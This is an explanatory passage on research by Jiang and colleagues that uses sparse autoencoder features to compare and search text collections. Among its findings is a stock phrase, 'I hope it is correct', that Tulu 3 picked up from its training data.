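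The five features with the largest differences matched the real difference fairly well, scoring 0.75 out of 1 on film descriptions with known genres and 0.80 on chatbot answers with known tones. The method also found larger differences between the answers of different chatbots than language models did when given the same task, and using the language models cost two to eight times as much. For example, Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models.

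Labels matter here because a single active token is enough to mark a document as having a feature. If a feature for "border" were labelled "gardening", a collection of customs reports would seem to be about gardening. Jiang and colleagues guarded against such errors by relabelling the 200 features with the largest differences and having a judge model check each finding against the documents. Relabelling all the features also improved searches, mainly in collections similar to the text used to write the new labels.

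SAE features were better than ordinary document embeddings mainly at finding properties other than topics. When Jiang and colleagues grouped 1,000 solutions to school maths problems, ordinary embeddings sorted them by content, such as money, time or counting objects. When they used only the SAE features with labels related to step-by-step reasoning, the solutions were sorted by style, with one group using words like "First" and "Then" and another using "so" and "since". In a search for text in which a model was stuck in a loop, ordinary embeddings returned a document about loops, while the SAE features returned one that repeated itself.

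A feature tied to one word also led to one of their most useful findings. In Tulu 3's training data, they noticed that features for maths and lists in the prompts tended to occur with features for "hope" in the answers. The cause was a stock phrase, "I hope it is correct", which the model had learned to add to its answers, even to some programming questions. A language model searching the same data had missed the pattern. A broader label for the "hope" features, such as "emotions", would have made the phrase harder to find.
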